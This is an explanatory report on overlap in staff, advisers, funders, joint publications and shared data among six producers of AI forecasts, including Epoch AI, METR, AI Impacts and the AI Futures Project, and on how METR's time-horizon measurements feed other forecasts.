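# Personnel, social and geographic overlap among producers of AI forecasts

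## Who are the main producers of AI forecasts, and what counts as overlap?

AI forecasts estimate how fast artificial intelligence will improve, when it will reach particular levels of ability, and what will follow. Much of the best-known work comes from a few small organisations, one grantmaker and one website, and some people have been involved with several of them. Ajeya Cotra, for example, wrote an influential forecast for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in 2020, was on the board of the research group Epoch AI in April 2026, and by late 2026 was on the technical staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems.

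Overlap matters because people who use forecasts tend to treat agreement as evidence. Suppose ten forecasters each misjudge a date by about ten years, and their errors are independent. Some will be too early and others too late, so their average will typically miss by only about three years. If all ten instead took their date from the same chart, their average would be as wrong as the chart. Their effective number, meaning the number of independent forecasters who would provide as much information, would then be one.

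Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) treat agreement as evidence in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation review that language models mostly drafted and the human researchers checked. They argue that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and that this is a stronger signal because the methods are independent. But they also describe forecasting from computing power as a young field with few independent models and modellers. They thank several people for feedback, including Cotra and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads another of the groups below. Forecasters who use very different methods can still read and comment on each other's drafts.

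### The six groups

AI Impacts is the oldest. Katja Grace and Paul Christiano founded it in 2014, according to the EA Forum's *AI Impacts* entry. The forum serves effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. Many AI forecasters and their funders come from this movement. AI Impacts' main product is a survey that asks researchers who publish at leading AI venues when they expect AI to reach various abilities. The survey had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023.

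AI Impacts is still active, but much smaller than it was. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander, who later coauthored a scenario with Kokotajlo, described it as a seven-person team whose monthly dinners had become a hub of the Bay Area AI scene. It now lists one researcher, Grace, and two support staff. It is based at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gave its location as Berkeley, California. It published nothing on its blog between December 2024 and October 2025, but has since released *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the results of a survey it ran in 2024. In November 2026 its front page also listed six blog posts above the one from October 2025, so they are presumably newer.

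Metaculus is a website where anyone can register and make predictions. According to the EA Forum, Anthony Aguirre, Greg Laughlin and Max Wainwright (two physical scientists and a data scientist) founded it in November 2015. The site scores members as questions resolve and, as Alexander explained in 2023, publishes a combined prediction for each question that gives more weight to members with better records. In 2022 Metaculus recruited more than 30 people to a team of Pro Forecasters. According to Sarma and colleagues, the community's median date for human-level AI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Only the site's top AI forecasters count as one of the six groups. Unlike the other groups, they are defined by their scores rather than their jobs, and they have no common workplace.

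Open Philanthropy is a grantmaker, and the group relevant here is the handful of its staff who have published AI forecasts. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell (2017)). On 18 November 2025 it took the name Coefficient Giving, in an announcement datelined San Francisco (Coefficient Giving (2025)). Its staff published their forecasts as long reports. Cotra's 2020 report estimated the computing power of the human brain, projected when AI developers would have enough computing power to match such estimates, and arrived at a median of around 2050. Tom Davidson's 2023 report added a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. The grantmaker is certainly active, since Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists a grant from it dated October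 2026. But Cotra is now at METR, so the forecasting group has at least partly dispersed.

Epoch AI started in 2021 as a group of volunteers who collected information on hundreds of machine learning models, according to its *Making sense of AI*. After a 2022 paper on trends in the computing power used to train AI, a founding team of seven under Jaime Sevilla turned the group into an organisation. At launch, they planned to measure trends in machine learning and use them to set the parameters of quantitative models of when advanced AI will arrive (Epoch AI). The team page listed 23 staff in April 2026. Epoch AI is fully remote and hires across time zones from Pacific to Central European.

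METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures what AI agents can do. It began as ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center, and later became a separate nonprofit. It counts 2023 as its first full year of operation. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes in about half of its attempts. In 2025 its researchers found that this had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Other people extrapolate from these measurements to make forecasts. METR has also collected forecasts itself. With the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress would be to speed up more than threefold if AI matched top human researchers on AI research tasks by 2027. Superforecaster is the psychologist Philip Tetlock's term for a generalist with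 a proven record of accuracy on short-run questions in forecasting tournaments. In late 2026 METR listed 27 technical and six operations staff, in addition to its leadership and policy staff.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit formerly called Artificial Intelligence Forecasting Inc., writes scenarios, which are dated narratives of how events could unfold. Kokotajlo, who used to work on scenario planning at OpenAI, leads a team of seven. Their best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, came out in April 2025, and a later one, *AI 2040: Plan A*, illustrates what they recommend to American policymakers. They also maintain a quantitative model of AI progress. The project's website doesn't list a founding date, and neither its about page nor METR's lists a home city.

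Four of the six have dated evidence of activity from the last months of 2026. The latest firm dates are early 2026 for Metaculus and December 2025 for the AI Futures Project, but that is no reason to think either has stopped.

### What the forecasts are about

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Forecasters usually express it as a probability distribution over years and summarise it by the median, the year by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. For a group, "median" can also mean the middle answer when everyone's answers are put in order.

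Comparisons between forecasts go wrong when the forecasts refer to different levels of ability. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) and high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) both refer to AI that can do about everything people can, but definitions of both vary. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reproduces a definition in which HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". An older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used the same label for machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is a lower standard.

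The other groups each forecast something different. Cotra's report dealt with transformative AI, which Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky had defined in 2016 as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The AI Futures Project has adopted a threshold at which AI matches or beats the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. In 2023, Alexander described two popular AGI questions on Metaculus. The harder one required a system to answer expert-level questions on any subject, pass programming interviews, assemble a Lego set and pass a Turing test.

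Differences in definition can outweigh all other differences between forecasts. In the 2023 survey, the median forecast was 2047 for HLMI but 2116 for the full automation of labour, although the two sound similar. Forecasters who use different definitions may therefore hold the same view of AI even if their medians are twenty years apart, or disagree even if both say 2035. Any comparison of two forecasters' views has to use the same definition for both.

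### Kinds of tie, and the evidence for them

A tie is a documented link between two forecasters or groups. The network is everyone with at least one personal or organisational tie to one of the six groups. Some ties imply much more contact than others, and the table lists them from most contact to least.

| Tie | What counts | Contact it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Two people on the same staff in the same period | Daily, and about the work itself |
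| Home | Two people who have both said publicly that they live or lived together | Daily, though not necessarily about AI |
| Office | People with different employers who work under one roof | Frequent, much of it by chance |
| Paper or project | Coauthors, or two groups that work on one study | Close for weeks or months, then perhaps none |
| Board or advisory role | A named role in another group | Probably a few conversations a year |
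| Event | The same conference, workshop or regular dinner | Hours or days |
| Funder | One donor who supports both | Some with the donor, none needed between recipients |
| City | Two people who live or work in the same urban area | None needed, though meeting is easier |

The ranking is rough, since some coauthors talk more than some colleagues do. It also measures only contact, and a funder might well affect what its recipients write even if they never meet.

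Organisations' own pages are the best evidence for a tie, followed by what the people concerned have published about themselves. Reference entries, such as those on the EA Forum, can fill gaps like a founding date that an organisation does not give. Facts about who lives with whom count only if the people themselves have made them public. This report leaves out addresses and private relationships altogether.

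Every affiliation also needs a date, because people in this field move often. A page from April 2026 lists Cotra on Epoch AI's board and a page from late 2026 lists her as working at METR, but she may not have held both positions at once. AI Impacts names 18 past contributors without saying when each was there. Kokotajlo and Christiano are both on the list, so they share a former project, but they may never have been colleagues there.

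Two forecasters with no documented tie may be strangers, or they may see each other every week. This creates a bias that is hard to remove, because people who write a lot online about their jobs, friends and finances will appear better connected than people who do not. Many AI forecasters write a lot online, so comparing the network with outsiders could overstate how much more closely its members are connected.

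### Overlap, shared views and shared errors

Overlap among forecasters does not imply that their views are alike, and similar views do not imply similar errors, though people who worry about a forecasting "bubble" often conflate the three. Sarma and colleagues observe that even coworkers who trained alike and study identical evidence frequently disagree widely about how soon AGI will come and how dangerous it will be. If they are right, even the closest tie in the table is compatible with wide disagreement. Similar views also need not be mistaken, since good evidence makes people agree too.

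Forecasters can make similar errors even when they have little social overlap. When Alexander graded the 2022 AI Impacts survey in 2023, AI had reached nine of its milestones, all sooner than the median answer and some before the survey was sent out. Eight of the nine fell outside the range that the experts had given as 90% likely. The respondents erred in the same direction as a group, though they were more than 700 researchers from across the field and are very unlikely to have all been colleagues or housemates. In the 2016 survey, which had nearly the same questions, six milestones came earlier than expected and six came later.

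Establishing a shared error requires an outcome to compare the forecasts with, and some outcomes are available for short-run questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared forecasts with results on several AI tests and found the median forecast close on most of them but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills. Judging by the reasons some respondents gave, the likely causes were failing to extend the existing trend and overestimating how reluctant AI companies would be to report high scores. Forecasters could make either mistake without having met. AGI timelines have no outcome to score against yet, so for now only the first two claims can be tested, about who is connected to whom and whether connected forecasters think more alike.

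## Which people have worked for or advised more than one of these groups?

At least seven people have worked for, sat on the board of or formally advised two or more of the five groups that are organisations. Ajeya Cotra and Daniel Kokotajlo have each had roles at three, and Tom Davidson, Holden Karnofsky, Jean-Stanislas Denain, Matt Putz and Asya Bergal at two. The sixth group, Metaculus's top AI forecasters, has no staff or board, so this count leaves it out.

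The true number is probably higher, because organisations often remove people from their websites after they leave, and staff biographies are usually only a few sentences long. Most biographies also list jobs in order but without years, so many of the dates below show only when an organisation listed the person.

### From Open Philanthropy to Epoch AI and METR

Five of the seven have worked at Open Philanthropy, and four of those five have also had a role at Epoch AI or METR.

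Ajeya Cotra joined Open Philanthropy as a research analyst in July 2016. According to METR's biography of her, she led the grantmaker's technical AI safety programme in 2024 and helped with the strategy for its AI giving in 2025. She has also been on the board of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation outside the six groups. Redwood's biography of her is undated, but it describes her as leading Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants, which suggests it was written around 2024.

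Cotra was probably on METR's staff and Epoch AI's board at the same time. In an online discussion under a post from 24 February 2026, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, described her as a very recent hire. Epoch AI still listed her on its board that April. The two roles overlapped if the discussion took place within a few weeks of the post.

When Epoch AI launched in 2022, its two advisers were Davidson, who was working at Open Philanthropy, and the researcher Neil Thompson. At the time, Epoch AI described its work as a close collaboration with Open Philanthropy and the research organisation Rethink Priorities. Davidson later joined Epoch AI's board. In *About me*, he lists Forethought, a research organisation, as his current employer, and Open Philanthropy and the UK's AI Security Institute as earlier ones.

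Epoch AI's board had four members in March 2026, according to the organization's *We're a team of scientists investigating the future of AI*. Two were its executive director, Jaime Sevilla, and its head of operations, María de la Lama. The other two, Davidson and Cotra, were outside members who had both worked at Open Philanthropy. A nonprofit's board can normally appoint and dismiss its director, so a board seat is a stronger tie than an advisory role, but this does not mean that the board has a say in individual forecasts.

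Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and was its Director of AI Strategy in November 2024. He was also an unpaid adviser to METR at the time, according to METR's biography of him. A later version lists him as a former adviser who is no longer affiliated with METR.

Matt Putz, a less prominent example, was a grantmaker at what is now Coefficient Giving, then worked at the European Commission's AI Office before becoming a visiting scholar at Forethought, according to Forethought's biography of him. He has since joined METR, where he leads the collection of human data for its time horizons, according to METR's biography. Forecasters elsewhere use these time horizons.

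Jean-Stanislas Denain is the only one of the seven who has been employed by both Epoch AI and METR. He was a senior researcher at Epoch AI in March and April 2026. The latest article on his Epoch AI page is from 7 July, and METR listed him as technical staff in late November, so he probably moved between those dates. At Epoch AI he led a team and wrote on subjects close to METR's, such as whether AI progress has sped up and how to track the automation of AI research.

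### From AI Impacts to the other groups

At least three of the past contributors whom AI Impacts names went on to important roles in or near the other groups.

Daniel Kokotajlo left a philosophy PhD to work at AI Impacts. His LessWrong profile then lists the Center on Long-Term Risk (a research nonprofit), OpenAI and the AI Futures Project. The profile gives no years, but TIME reports that he joined OpenAI in 2022 and resigned two years later, so he must have left AI Impacts by 2022. In spring 2026 he was director of the AI Futures Project and a research adviser to Epoch AI, another forecasting organisation.

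Asya Bergal was a researcher at AI Impacts before she joined Open Philanthropy in April 2021. In Romero's staff announcement, *New Staff in Operations, Programs, and Research (2021)*, Bergal says she had enjoyed helping with the basic thinking behind Open Philanthropy's AI funding. Coefficient Giving's biography of her lists her on the team that funds people and organisations working on global catastrophic risks. Putz was once on the same team, though perhaps not in the same years. Both made grants, and neither is among the few staff whose published forecasts made Open Philanthropy one of the six groups.

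Paul Christiano co-founded AI Impacts and oversaw the project that became METR. He is not among the seven because his role in that project was at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), before METR became independent. According to ARC, he founded it in 2021. METR grew out of Barnes's evaluation project there, which METR's biography of board member Emma Abele describes as "under" Christiano.

This table gives the dates for the seven.

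| Person | Role | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Open Philanthropy, several research and grantmaking roles | July 2016 to at least 2025 | Open Philanthropy; METR |
| Cotra | Epoch AI, board member | Listed in March and April 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Cotra | METR, technical staff | Listed in late November 2026 | METR |
| Davidson | Open Philanthropy, staff | There in 2022, since left | Epoch AI; Davidson |
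| Davidson | Epoch AI, adviser, then board member | Adviser in 2022; on the board in March and April 2026 | Epoch AI; Epoch AI |
| Kokotajlo | AI Impacts, staff | Ended by 2022 | Kokotajlo; TIME |
| Kokotajlo | AI Futures Project, executive director | Listed in December 2026 | AI Futures Project |
| Kokotajlo | Epoch AI, research adviser | Listed in March and April 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Karnofsky | Open Philanthropy, co-founder and Director of AI Strategy | Director in November 2024 | METR |
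| Karnofsky | METR, unpaid adviser | Listed in November 2024, since ended | METR; METR |
| Denain | Epoch AI, senior researcher | Listed in March and April 2026; last article July 2026 | Epoch AI; Epoch AI |
| Denain | METR, technical staff | Listed in late November 2026 | METR |
| Putz | Coefficient Giving, grantmaker | No dates given | Forethought |
| Putz | METR, technical staff | Listed in late November 2026 | METR |
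| Bergal | AI Impacts, researcher | Before April 2021 | Romero |
| Bergal | Open Philanthropy, grantmaker | From April 2021 | Coefficient Giving |

Davidson in 2022, Karnofsky in 2024 and Kokotajlo in 2026 each had duties in two groups at once, which gave those groups a regular reason to talk. Putz, Bergal and Denain moved from one employer to another. They will have taken acquaintances and habits of thought with them, but they had no continuing duty to stay in touch with their former employers.

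### How many people does each pair of groups share?

The next table counts everyone who has had a formal role at both organisations in a pair, even if at different times. The last column lists people whose role in one of the two was less direct, or whose own biography is not the source.

| Pair | Formal role at both | Number | Possible additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Open Philanthropy | Cotra, Karnofsky, Putz | 3 | Jasmine Dhaliwal |
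| Epoch AI and Open Philanthropy | Cotra, Davidson | 2 | |
| Epoch AI and METR | Cotra, Denain | 2 | |
| Epoch AI and AI Impacts | Kokotajlo | 1 | Tom Adamczewski |
| Epoch AI and AI Futures Project | Kokotajlo | 1 | |
| AI Impacts and AI Futures Project | Kokotajlo | 1 | |
| AI Impacts and Open Philanthropy | Bergal | 1 | |
| AI Impacts and METR | None | 0 | Christiano |
| METR and AI Futures Project | None | 0 | Nikola Jurkovic |
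| AI Futures Project and Open Philanthropy | None | 0 | |

Seven of the ten pairs have someone in common, but Cotra and Kokotajlo account for six of the eleven entries. Without them, only four pairs would have anyone in common, and the AI Futures Project would have no one in common with any of the other groups. Counting only Open Philanthropy's forecasters would also reduce the overlap, because it would exclude Bergal and Putz. METR and Open Philanthropy would then have two people in common, and AI Impacts and Open Philanthropy would have none.

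Three more people could be added, which would raise the numbers. Jurkovic co-wrote the timelines forecast published with *AI 2027*, according to the AI Futures Project's *About Us*, and was writing for METR in March 2026. Adamczewski, an engineer at Epoch AI, wrote a report that improved on an earlier AI Impacts analysis, though AI Impacts does not list him as a contributor. Dhaliwal works at METR, and a LessWrong commenter identified her as a former chief of staff at Open Philanthropy.

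Commenting on a draft is a still weaker kind of advice. The AI Futures Project thanks several dozen reviewers of *AI 2027* by name, out of the hundreds of people who read it before publication. They include Karnofsky, as well as Cotra, Denain, Jurkovic and Ryan Greenblatt, who were all at METR at some point in 2026. If reviewing counted as advising, METR and the AI Futures Project would share at least five people instead of none. The AI Futures Project and Open Philanthropy would share at least two, Cotra and Karnofsky, also up from none.

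### The dispute over METR's staff

The same problem of definition came up in an argument on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. Under the 24 February 2026 post about responsible scaling policies (AI companies' commitments to match their safeguards to what their models can do), one commenter argued that evaluating AI models, at METR and elsewhere, had absorbed much of the talent available for AI safety. Barnes replied that only two or three of METR's current employees had been in full-time technical AI safety jobs before they joined. She said she tracks this because she does not want to pull people away from other good work.

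Another commenter recognised about half the names on METR's staff list as people who had been around AI safety for four to eight years. The commenter named 14, including Barnes, and gave a short history for each. Lawrence Chan, for instance, had done a PhD at a Berkeley centre for AI safety and then worked at Redwood Research and ARC. Hjalmar Wijk had held two summer fellowships in the field in 2019. Sydney Von Arx had co-founded the Atlas Fellowship, a programme for talented young people, and Kit Harris had spent seven years at the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy.

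Barnes had already been counting Chan and Daniel Filan, and she added David Rein, whom the commenter had missed, as the clearest example. She left out Von Arx, Harris and Dhaliwal because their earlier work was not technical. As far as she knew, Wijk, Megan Kinniment and Michael Chen had not previously held a full-time AI safety job. Jurkovic had come straight from his undergraduate degree. She did not think Joel Becker's grantmaking had been close to full-time. Chris Painter, now METR's president, had mostly worked on other things, and his early AI safety research was a part-time contract with Barnes. She was willing to count herself, thought it reasonable to count Cotra's grantmaking, and was unsure about Thomas Kwa, who had been at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

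They disagreed very little about what anyone had done. Barnes edited her first comment to emphasize its qualifiers and called her earlier wording an overstatement. The person who made the original complaint agreed that METR had taken less talent than Anthropic or OpenAI. Still, the number of METR employees with a prior connection ranges from 2 to 14, depending on the standard used.

| Standard | Who meets it | Number |
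|---|---|---|
| Several years around AI safety, in any capacity | Everyone on the commenter's list | 14 |
| A full-time technical AI safety job before METR | Chan, Filan and Rein; possibly Barnes, Cotra and Kwa | 3 to 6 |
| A job at, or joint project with, another of the six groups | Cotra, Dhaliwal and Jurkovic | 3 |
| A job at another of the six groups | Cotra and Dhaliwal | 2 |

Barnes's standard works well for the question she and the commenter were arguing about, whether METR had used up scarce talent, but less well for studying shared views. A summer intern or an undergraduate who runs an AI safety club can absorb the community's assumptions about timelines without ever having a job in the field. The commenter's broad standard would include both, but it depends on whom one well-connected person happens to recognise, so someone else could get a different number from the same staff list.

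### How many staff have no visible link?

Most people at these organisations have no visible earlier job at any of the others. The evidence is best for the AI Futures Project, which publishes a biography for each of its seven staff. Only Kokotajlo's career includes another of the six groups. The other six staff came from elsewhere, including a policy advocacy group, AI safety fellowships and software projects.

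Of the 33 technical and operations staff whom METR listed in late November 2026, three (Cotra, Denain and Putz) had worked at another of the groups. The other 30, about nine in ten, had no visible link to another group. Some came from outside the field. According to METR's biographies, Paarth Shah is a software engineer who spent seven years at a startup, and Wilder Seitz previously worked in film and theatre.

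METR's two most senior people, Beth Barnes and Chris Painter, did not come from the other groups either. According to their METR biographies, Barnes worked with DeepMind's chief scientist on forecasting progress in deep learning, then worked at OpenAI, and Painter was previously a fellow at the US Department of Defense's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center.

None of the 23 staff whom Epoch AI listed in April 2026 has a visible earlier job at another of the groups. Denain moved to METR later. The list is weaker evidence because it gives only names and job titles, not past jobs. The biographies of Epoch AI's seven founders are somewhat more informative, and none includes a job at the other four organisations, though Tamay Besiroglu had led strategy for Metaculus. Only three of the founders (Sevilla, Anson Ho and Edu Roldán) were still on the staff in April 2026.

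The three lists name 62 different people, because Denain appears twice. Cotra, Denain, Putz and Kokotajlo, about 6% of the 62, have also been on the staff of another of the groups. The lists run from April to December 2026, so this figure is only approximate for the year. It is also a minimum, because nobody has published full career histories for most of the other 58.

The share rises sharply if a common employer outside the six groups also counts. At the AI Futures Project it goes from one person in seven to four, even if one looks only for connections with METR:

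- Kokotajlo worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, and so did Kinniment, according to METR's biography of Megan Kinniment.
- Thomas Larsen did research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Kwa also worked.
- Nicole Sanna ran operations at the Atlas Fellowship, which Von Arx co-founded.
- Brendan Halstead was a scholar at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Filan was a manager there, according to METR's biography of Daniel Filan.

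These people may never have met. Kokotajlo and Kinniment could have been at the Center on Long-Term Risk in different years, and a programme like MATS has many scholars. But the pattern suggests that the forecasting groups recruit from a wider AI safety community, and that many of the connections between them are through organisations that do not forecast AI. A study that only looked for moves between the six groups would miss most of these connections.

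### Leaders or ordinary staff?

Epoch AI's overlap with the other groups is almost entirely among its board members and advisers. In April 2026 it had two outside board members and five advisers. Three of those seven (Davidson, Cotra and Kokotajlo) had worked at another of the groups. None of its 23 staff had, as far as their careers are known. At the AI Futures Project, the director is the only person who has worked at another of the groups.

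METR's current links, by contrast, come from hiring. It employs Cotra, Denain and Putz, all with the title "technical staff", although Cotra had led a grant programme, Denain had led a team at Epoch AI and Putz now leads part of METR's data collection. None of the seven people in the table of careers has moved from a job at METR to one at another of the groups.

The 6% figure therefore understates how connected the groups' most influential people are. It counts an operations assistant the same as Kokotajlo, who decides what the AI Futures Project works on, and it leaves out board members and advisers who are not on anyone's staff, such as Davidson. But engineers and junior researchers do much of the dataset building and testing, and few have a visible history with another group. If shared careers make forecasts more alike, the effect should be easier to find in the choice of questions and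 in the forecasts leaders publish under their own names than in the underlying measurements.

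## What money, publications and data do the groups share?

Two donors supply most of the money the groups have in common. Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation with Cari Tuna has been Open Philanthropy's main funder, has supported Epoch AI, AI Impacts and Metaculus. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has supported those three as well as METR and the AI Futures Project. He gives mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which recommends grants for him and a few other donors to make.

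| Recipient | From Open Philanthropy | Recommended by SFF |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | $47.8 million, 2022–2026 | $1.2 million, 2024–2026 |
| Metaculus | $11.3 million, 2022–2024, after an earlier grant in 2019 | $750,000, 2025 |
| AI Impacts | At least $1.4 million, 2020–2023, after an earlier grant in 2018 | $1.7 million, 2019–2026 |
| METR | None known, but $1.25 million in 2022 to ARC, then its parent | $4.3 million, 2023–2026, plus up to $1.9 million in matching |
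| AI Futures Project | None known | $3.3 million, 2024–2026, plus up to $500,000 in matching |

The totals are sums of individual grants that funders and recipients have published. Donors pay matching money only if the recipient also raises funds elsewhere.

### Open Philanthropy's grants

Epoch AI relies heavily on this funder. It lists nine grants from the funder, which make up about 96% of the donations for which it gives an amount. The list leaves out gifts under $70,000 and income from contracts. Nearly half of the total came in a single grant of $22.7 million in October 2026. Most of the money is for general support, but some is for particular products, such as $2.74 million in March 2026 for a public tracker of data centres. An early grant of $188,558, which Epoch AI dates to February 2023, was for research into broad questions about AI, or "worldview investigations", according to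 Open Philanthropy's *Epoch AI worldview investigations*.

Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* dates a two-year grant of $4,132,488 to February 2025, while Epoch AI lists the same amount under April 2024. The total is the same either way, but anyone comparing funding with forecasts year by year would have to choose one of the dates.

Metaculus received $5.5 million in May 2022, according to Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform Development*, followed by $3 million in April 2023 and $2.75 million in April 2024. Open Philanthropy said it expected the work to produce better forecasts in areas relevant to its own grantmaking, including AI, so it was paying for forecasts that it also intended to use.

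AI Impacts is in a similar position on a smaller scale. Open Philanthropy lists grants to it of $50,000, $364,893, $345,000 and $620,000. According to Good Ventures' *AI Impacts — Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the $345,000 grant was made in August 2023 for an expert survey, presumably that year's. Open Philanthropy has helped pay for a prediction site, a survey and much of the public data on AI trends, while some of its staff were publishing forecasts.

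### Who funds METR and the AI Futures Project?

METR has a wider range of donors. It names the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, as its first large institutional funder. Its other supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the UK's AI Security Institute, SFF, pooled funds and people from the trading firm Jane Street. It doesn't name Coefficient Giving, but its list ends with "many others", so a grant is possible. When METR was a team at the Alignment Research Center, Open Philanthropy gave the centre $1.25 million over two years, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)*, a copy of the funder's grant record. The grant was for the whole centre, and it is unknown how much reached the team.

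METR and Open Philanthropy share more people than any other pair of groups, but there is no known direct grant between them. Ranking the pairs by money would therefore give quite different results from ranking them by careers.

The AI Futures Project gets most of its money from SFF and "a major individual donor", whom it does not name. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether that donor also supports another of the groups.

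SFF's recommendations combine Tallinn's judgement with that of a group of evaluators, of whom there were twelve in 2025, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Each evaluator estimated how much good additional money would do at each organisation, and they revised these estimates after discussing them. Tallinn decided how much to defer to each evaluator, software calculated the amounts, and he could then adjust them. The AI Futures Project received the largest recommendation of the round, $2.04 million, about three-quarters of which came from the six evaluators on the main track. The largest part of METR's $548,000 came from a different track with three evaluators. So a few people who read the same applications have some control over money for several groups, but they don't all favour the same ones.

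The two main donors, Tallinn and Moskovitz, both supported Epoch AI and AI Impacts through SFF's 2026 round. Moskovitz gave $542,000 of the $646,000 that went to Epoch AI, but he did not join in the grants to METR or the AI Futures Project. Counting SFF and Open Philanthropy as separate funders of Epoch AI would therefore overstate how varied its support is.

Epoch AI and METR share some smaller sources of funding. Schmidt Sciences has given to both, and the European AI Office has engaged both for technical advice.

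### Paid work and independence

Epoch AI works for AI companies, while METR refuses their money. Epoch AI's published list of collaborations and consultations includes OpenAI, for which it developed the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, as well as Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. The list also includes METR, for which Epoch AI worked on a software engineering benchmark in 2025. The list doesn't include prices, so the size of the METR project is unknown.

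Before accepting a project, Epoch AI asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it can publish. It promises to disclose research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry, and it does not lobby. It invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks within a diversified portfolio, so it has some financial stake in the industry whose progress it measures.

METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, though they give it large amounts of free model usage. It can no longer take donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Its founder, Barnes, once wrote that it was open to gifts from employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as these gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR also has a conflict-of-interest policy, and in its reports on companies it discloses any conflicts it can't remove. The AI Futures Project makes no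 statement about independence in its description of its funding.

These policies deal with companies and clients, not with whether groups that share philanthropic backers are independent of each other, which matters more to anyone averaging their forecasts. Epoch AI's editorial policy, for instance, would stop a donor from rewriting a report, but a donor can still affect the field by choosing which forecasters get money to hire staff.

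### Who writes with whom?

The groups appear to publish together much less often than they comment on each other's drafts. The clearest example is the analysis of a 2025 forecasting survey, which Epoch AI published in collaboration with the AI Futures Project and AI Digest, a website that explains recent developments in AI.

The following hand count covers six works on AI forecasting in which people from at least two groups had some part. A work is joint if its credited authors, whether people or organisations, came from two of the six groups when it appeared. Giving feedback, reviewing a draft or answering a survey does not count. In one of the works, the Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar compare Epoch AI's timeline model with other people's forecasts.

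| Work | Credited authors | Joint? | Other involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis of the 2025 survey | AI Futures Project, AI Digest, Epoch AI | Yes | Thanks Eli Lifland and Jean-Stanislas Denain, among others |
| *AI 2027* scenario | Four members of the AI Futures Project, and Scott Alexander | No | Ajeya Cotra, Holden Karnofsky and Denain reviewed it |
| Timelines forecast published with *AI 2027* | Included Nikola Jurkovic | No | Jurkovic later joined METR |
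| Study of expert forecasts, 2025 | METR, Forecasting Research Institute | No | Eight AI forecasting experts took part |
| Comparison with Epoch AI's model | Forecasting Research Institute, Hadshar | No | Thanks Epoch AI staff |
| RAND review, 2026 | Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues | No | Thanks Cotra and Daniel Kokotajlo |

Only one of the six works is joint, and the total could be zero if only named individuals counted, not organisations. Someone at Epoch AI wrote its text in the first person singular and thanks Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, for feedback. The count doesn't measure how often forecasters work together in general, because it includes only works that already had some link between groups.

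The rules also exclude a report by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues on grants made by the Long-Term Future Fund, an effective altruism funder, between May 2023 and March 2024. Its nine authors include Lifland and Thomas Larsen, both now at the AI Futures Project, and Lawrence Chan, who was at METR in early 2026. The report is about grants, not forecasts, but evaluating applications together may well involve more discussion than commenting on a draft.

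The survey analysis is linked to more of the groups than its credits suggest. AI Digest received $550,000 from Open Philanthropy through its parent organisation, Sage, which Lifland co-founded and still advises. The AI Futures Project was therefore working with two partners funded by Open Philanthropy, though it has no known funding from Open Philanthropy itself. Of the survey's five benchmarks, RE-Bench came from METR and FrontierMath from Epoch AI. The survey also used the same definition of HLMI as AI Impacts, and Cotra was a respondent.

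### How METR's measurements enter other forecasts

Forecasters can depend on each other's work without exchanging money or being in contact. METR says in *Why donate?* that its research is now "central to forecasts" of when AI will have transformative effects. The AI Futures Project considers METR's time-horizon trend, despite its flaws, the best single piece of evidence about when AI will automate coding.

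In its simplest form, a forecast based on time horizons has three steps:

1. METR measures the time horizons of successive AI models and estimates how long the horizon takes to double.
2. A forecaster chooses the horizon at which AI could take over some kind of work, such as coding at an AI company.
3. The forecaster counts the doublings needed to get there and multiplies by the doubling time.

A horizon that is $H_0$ today and doubles every $d$ months will reach a target $H^*$ in $d \log_2(H^*/H_0)$ months. In an invented example, the horizon is 16 hours and doubles every seven months. A forecaster who thinks AI needs a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a working year, would expect it after about seven doublings, or 49 months. Another who thinks 500 hours is enough would expect it after about five, or 35 months.

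If METR finds that the doubling time is four months, the two forecasts fall to 28 and 20 months. Both become more than a year shorter, and the gap between them shrinks from 14 months to eight, even though the forecasters may never have heard of each other. An error in the new doubling time would make both forecasts wrong.

METR measures $H_0$ and $d$ for this calculation, and the AI Futures Project supplies $H^*$, which is a judgement. Forecasters can disagree about $H^*$ and about whether the doublings will speed up or slow down. One member of the AI Futures Project has said that he and Lifland prefer different settings for various parameters of the same model.

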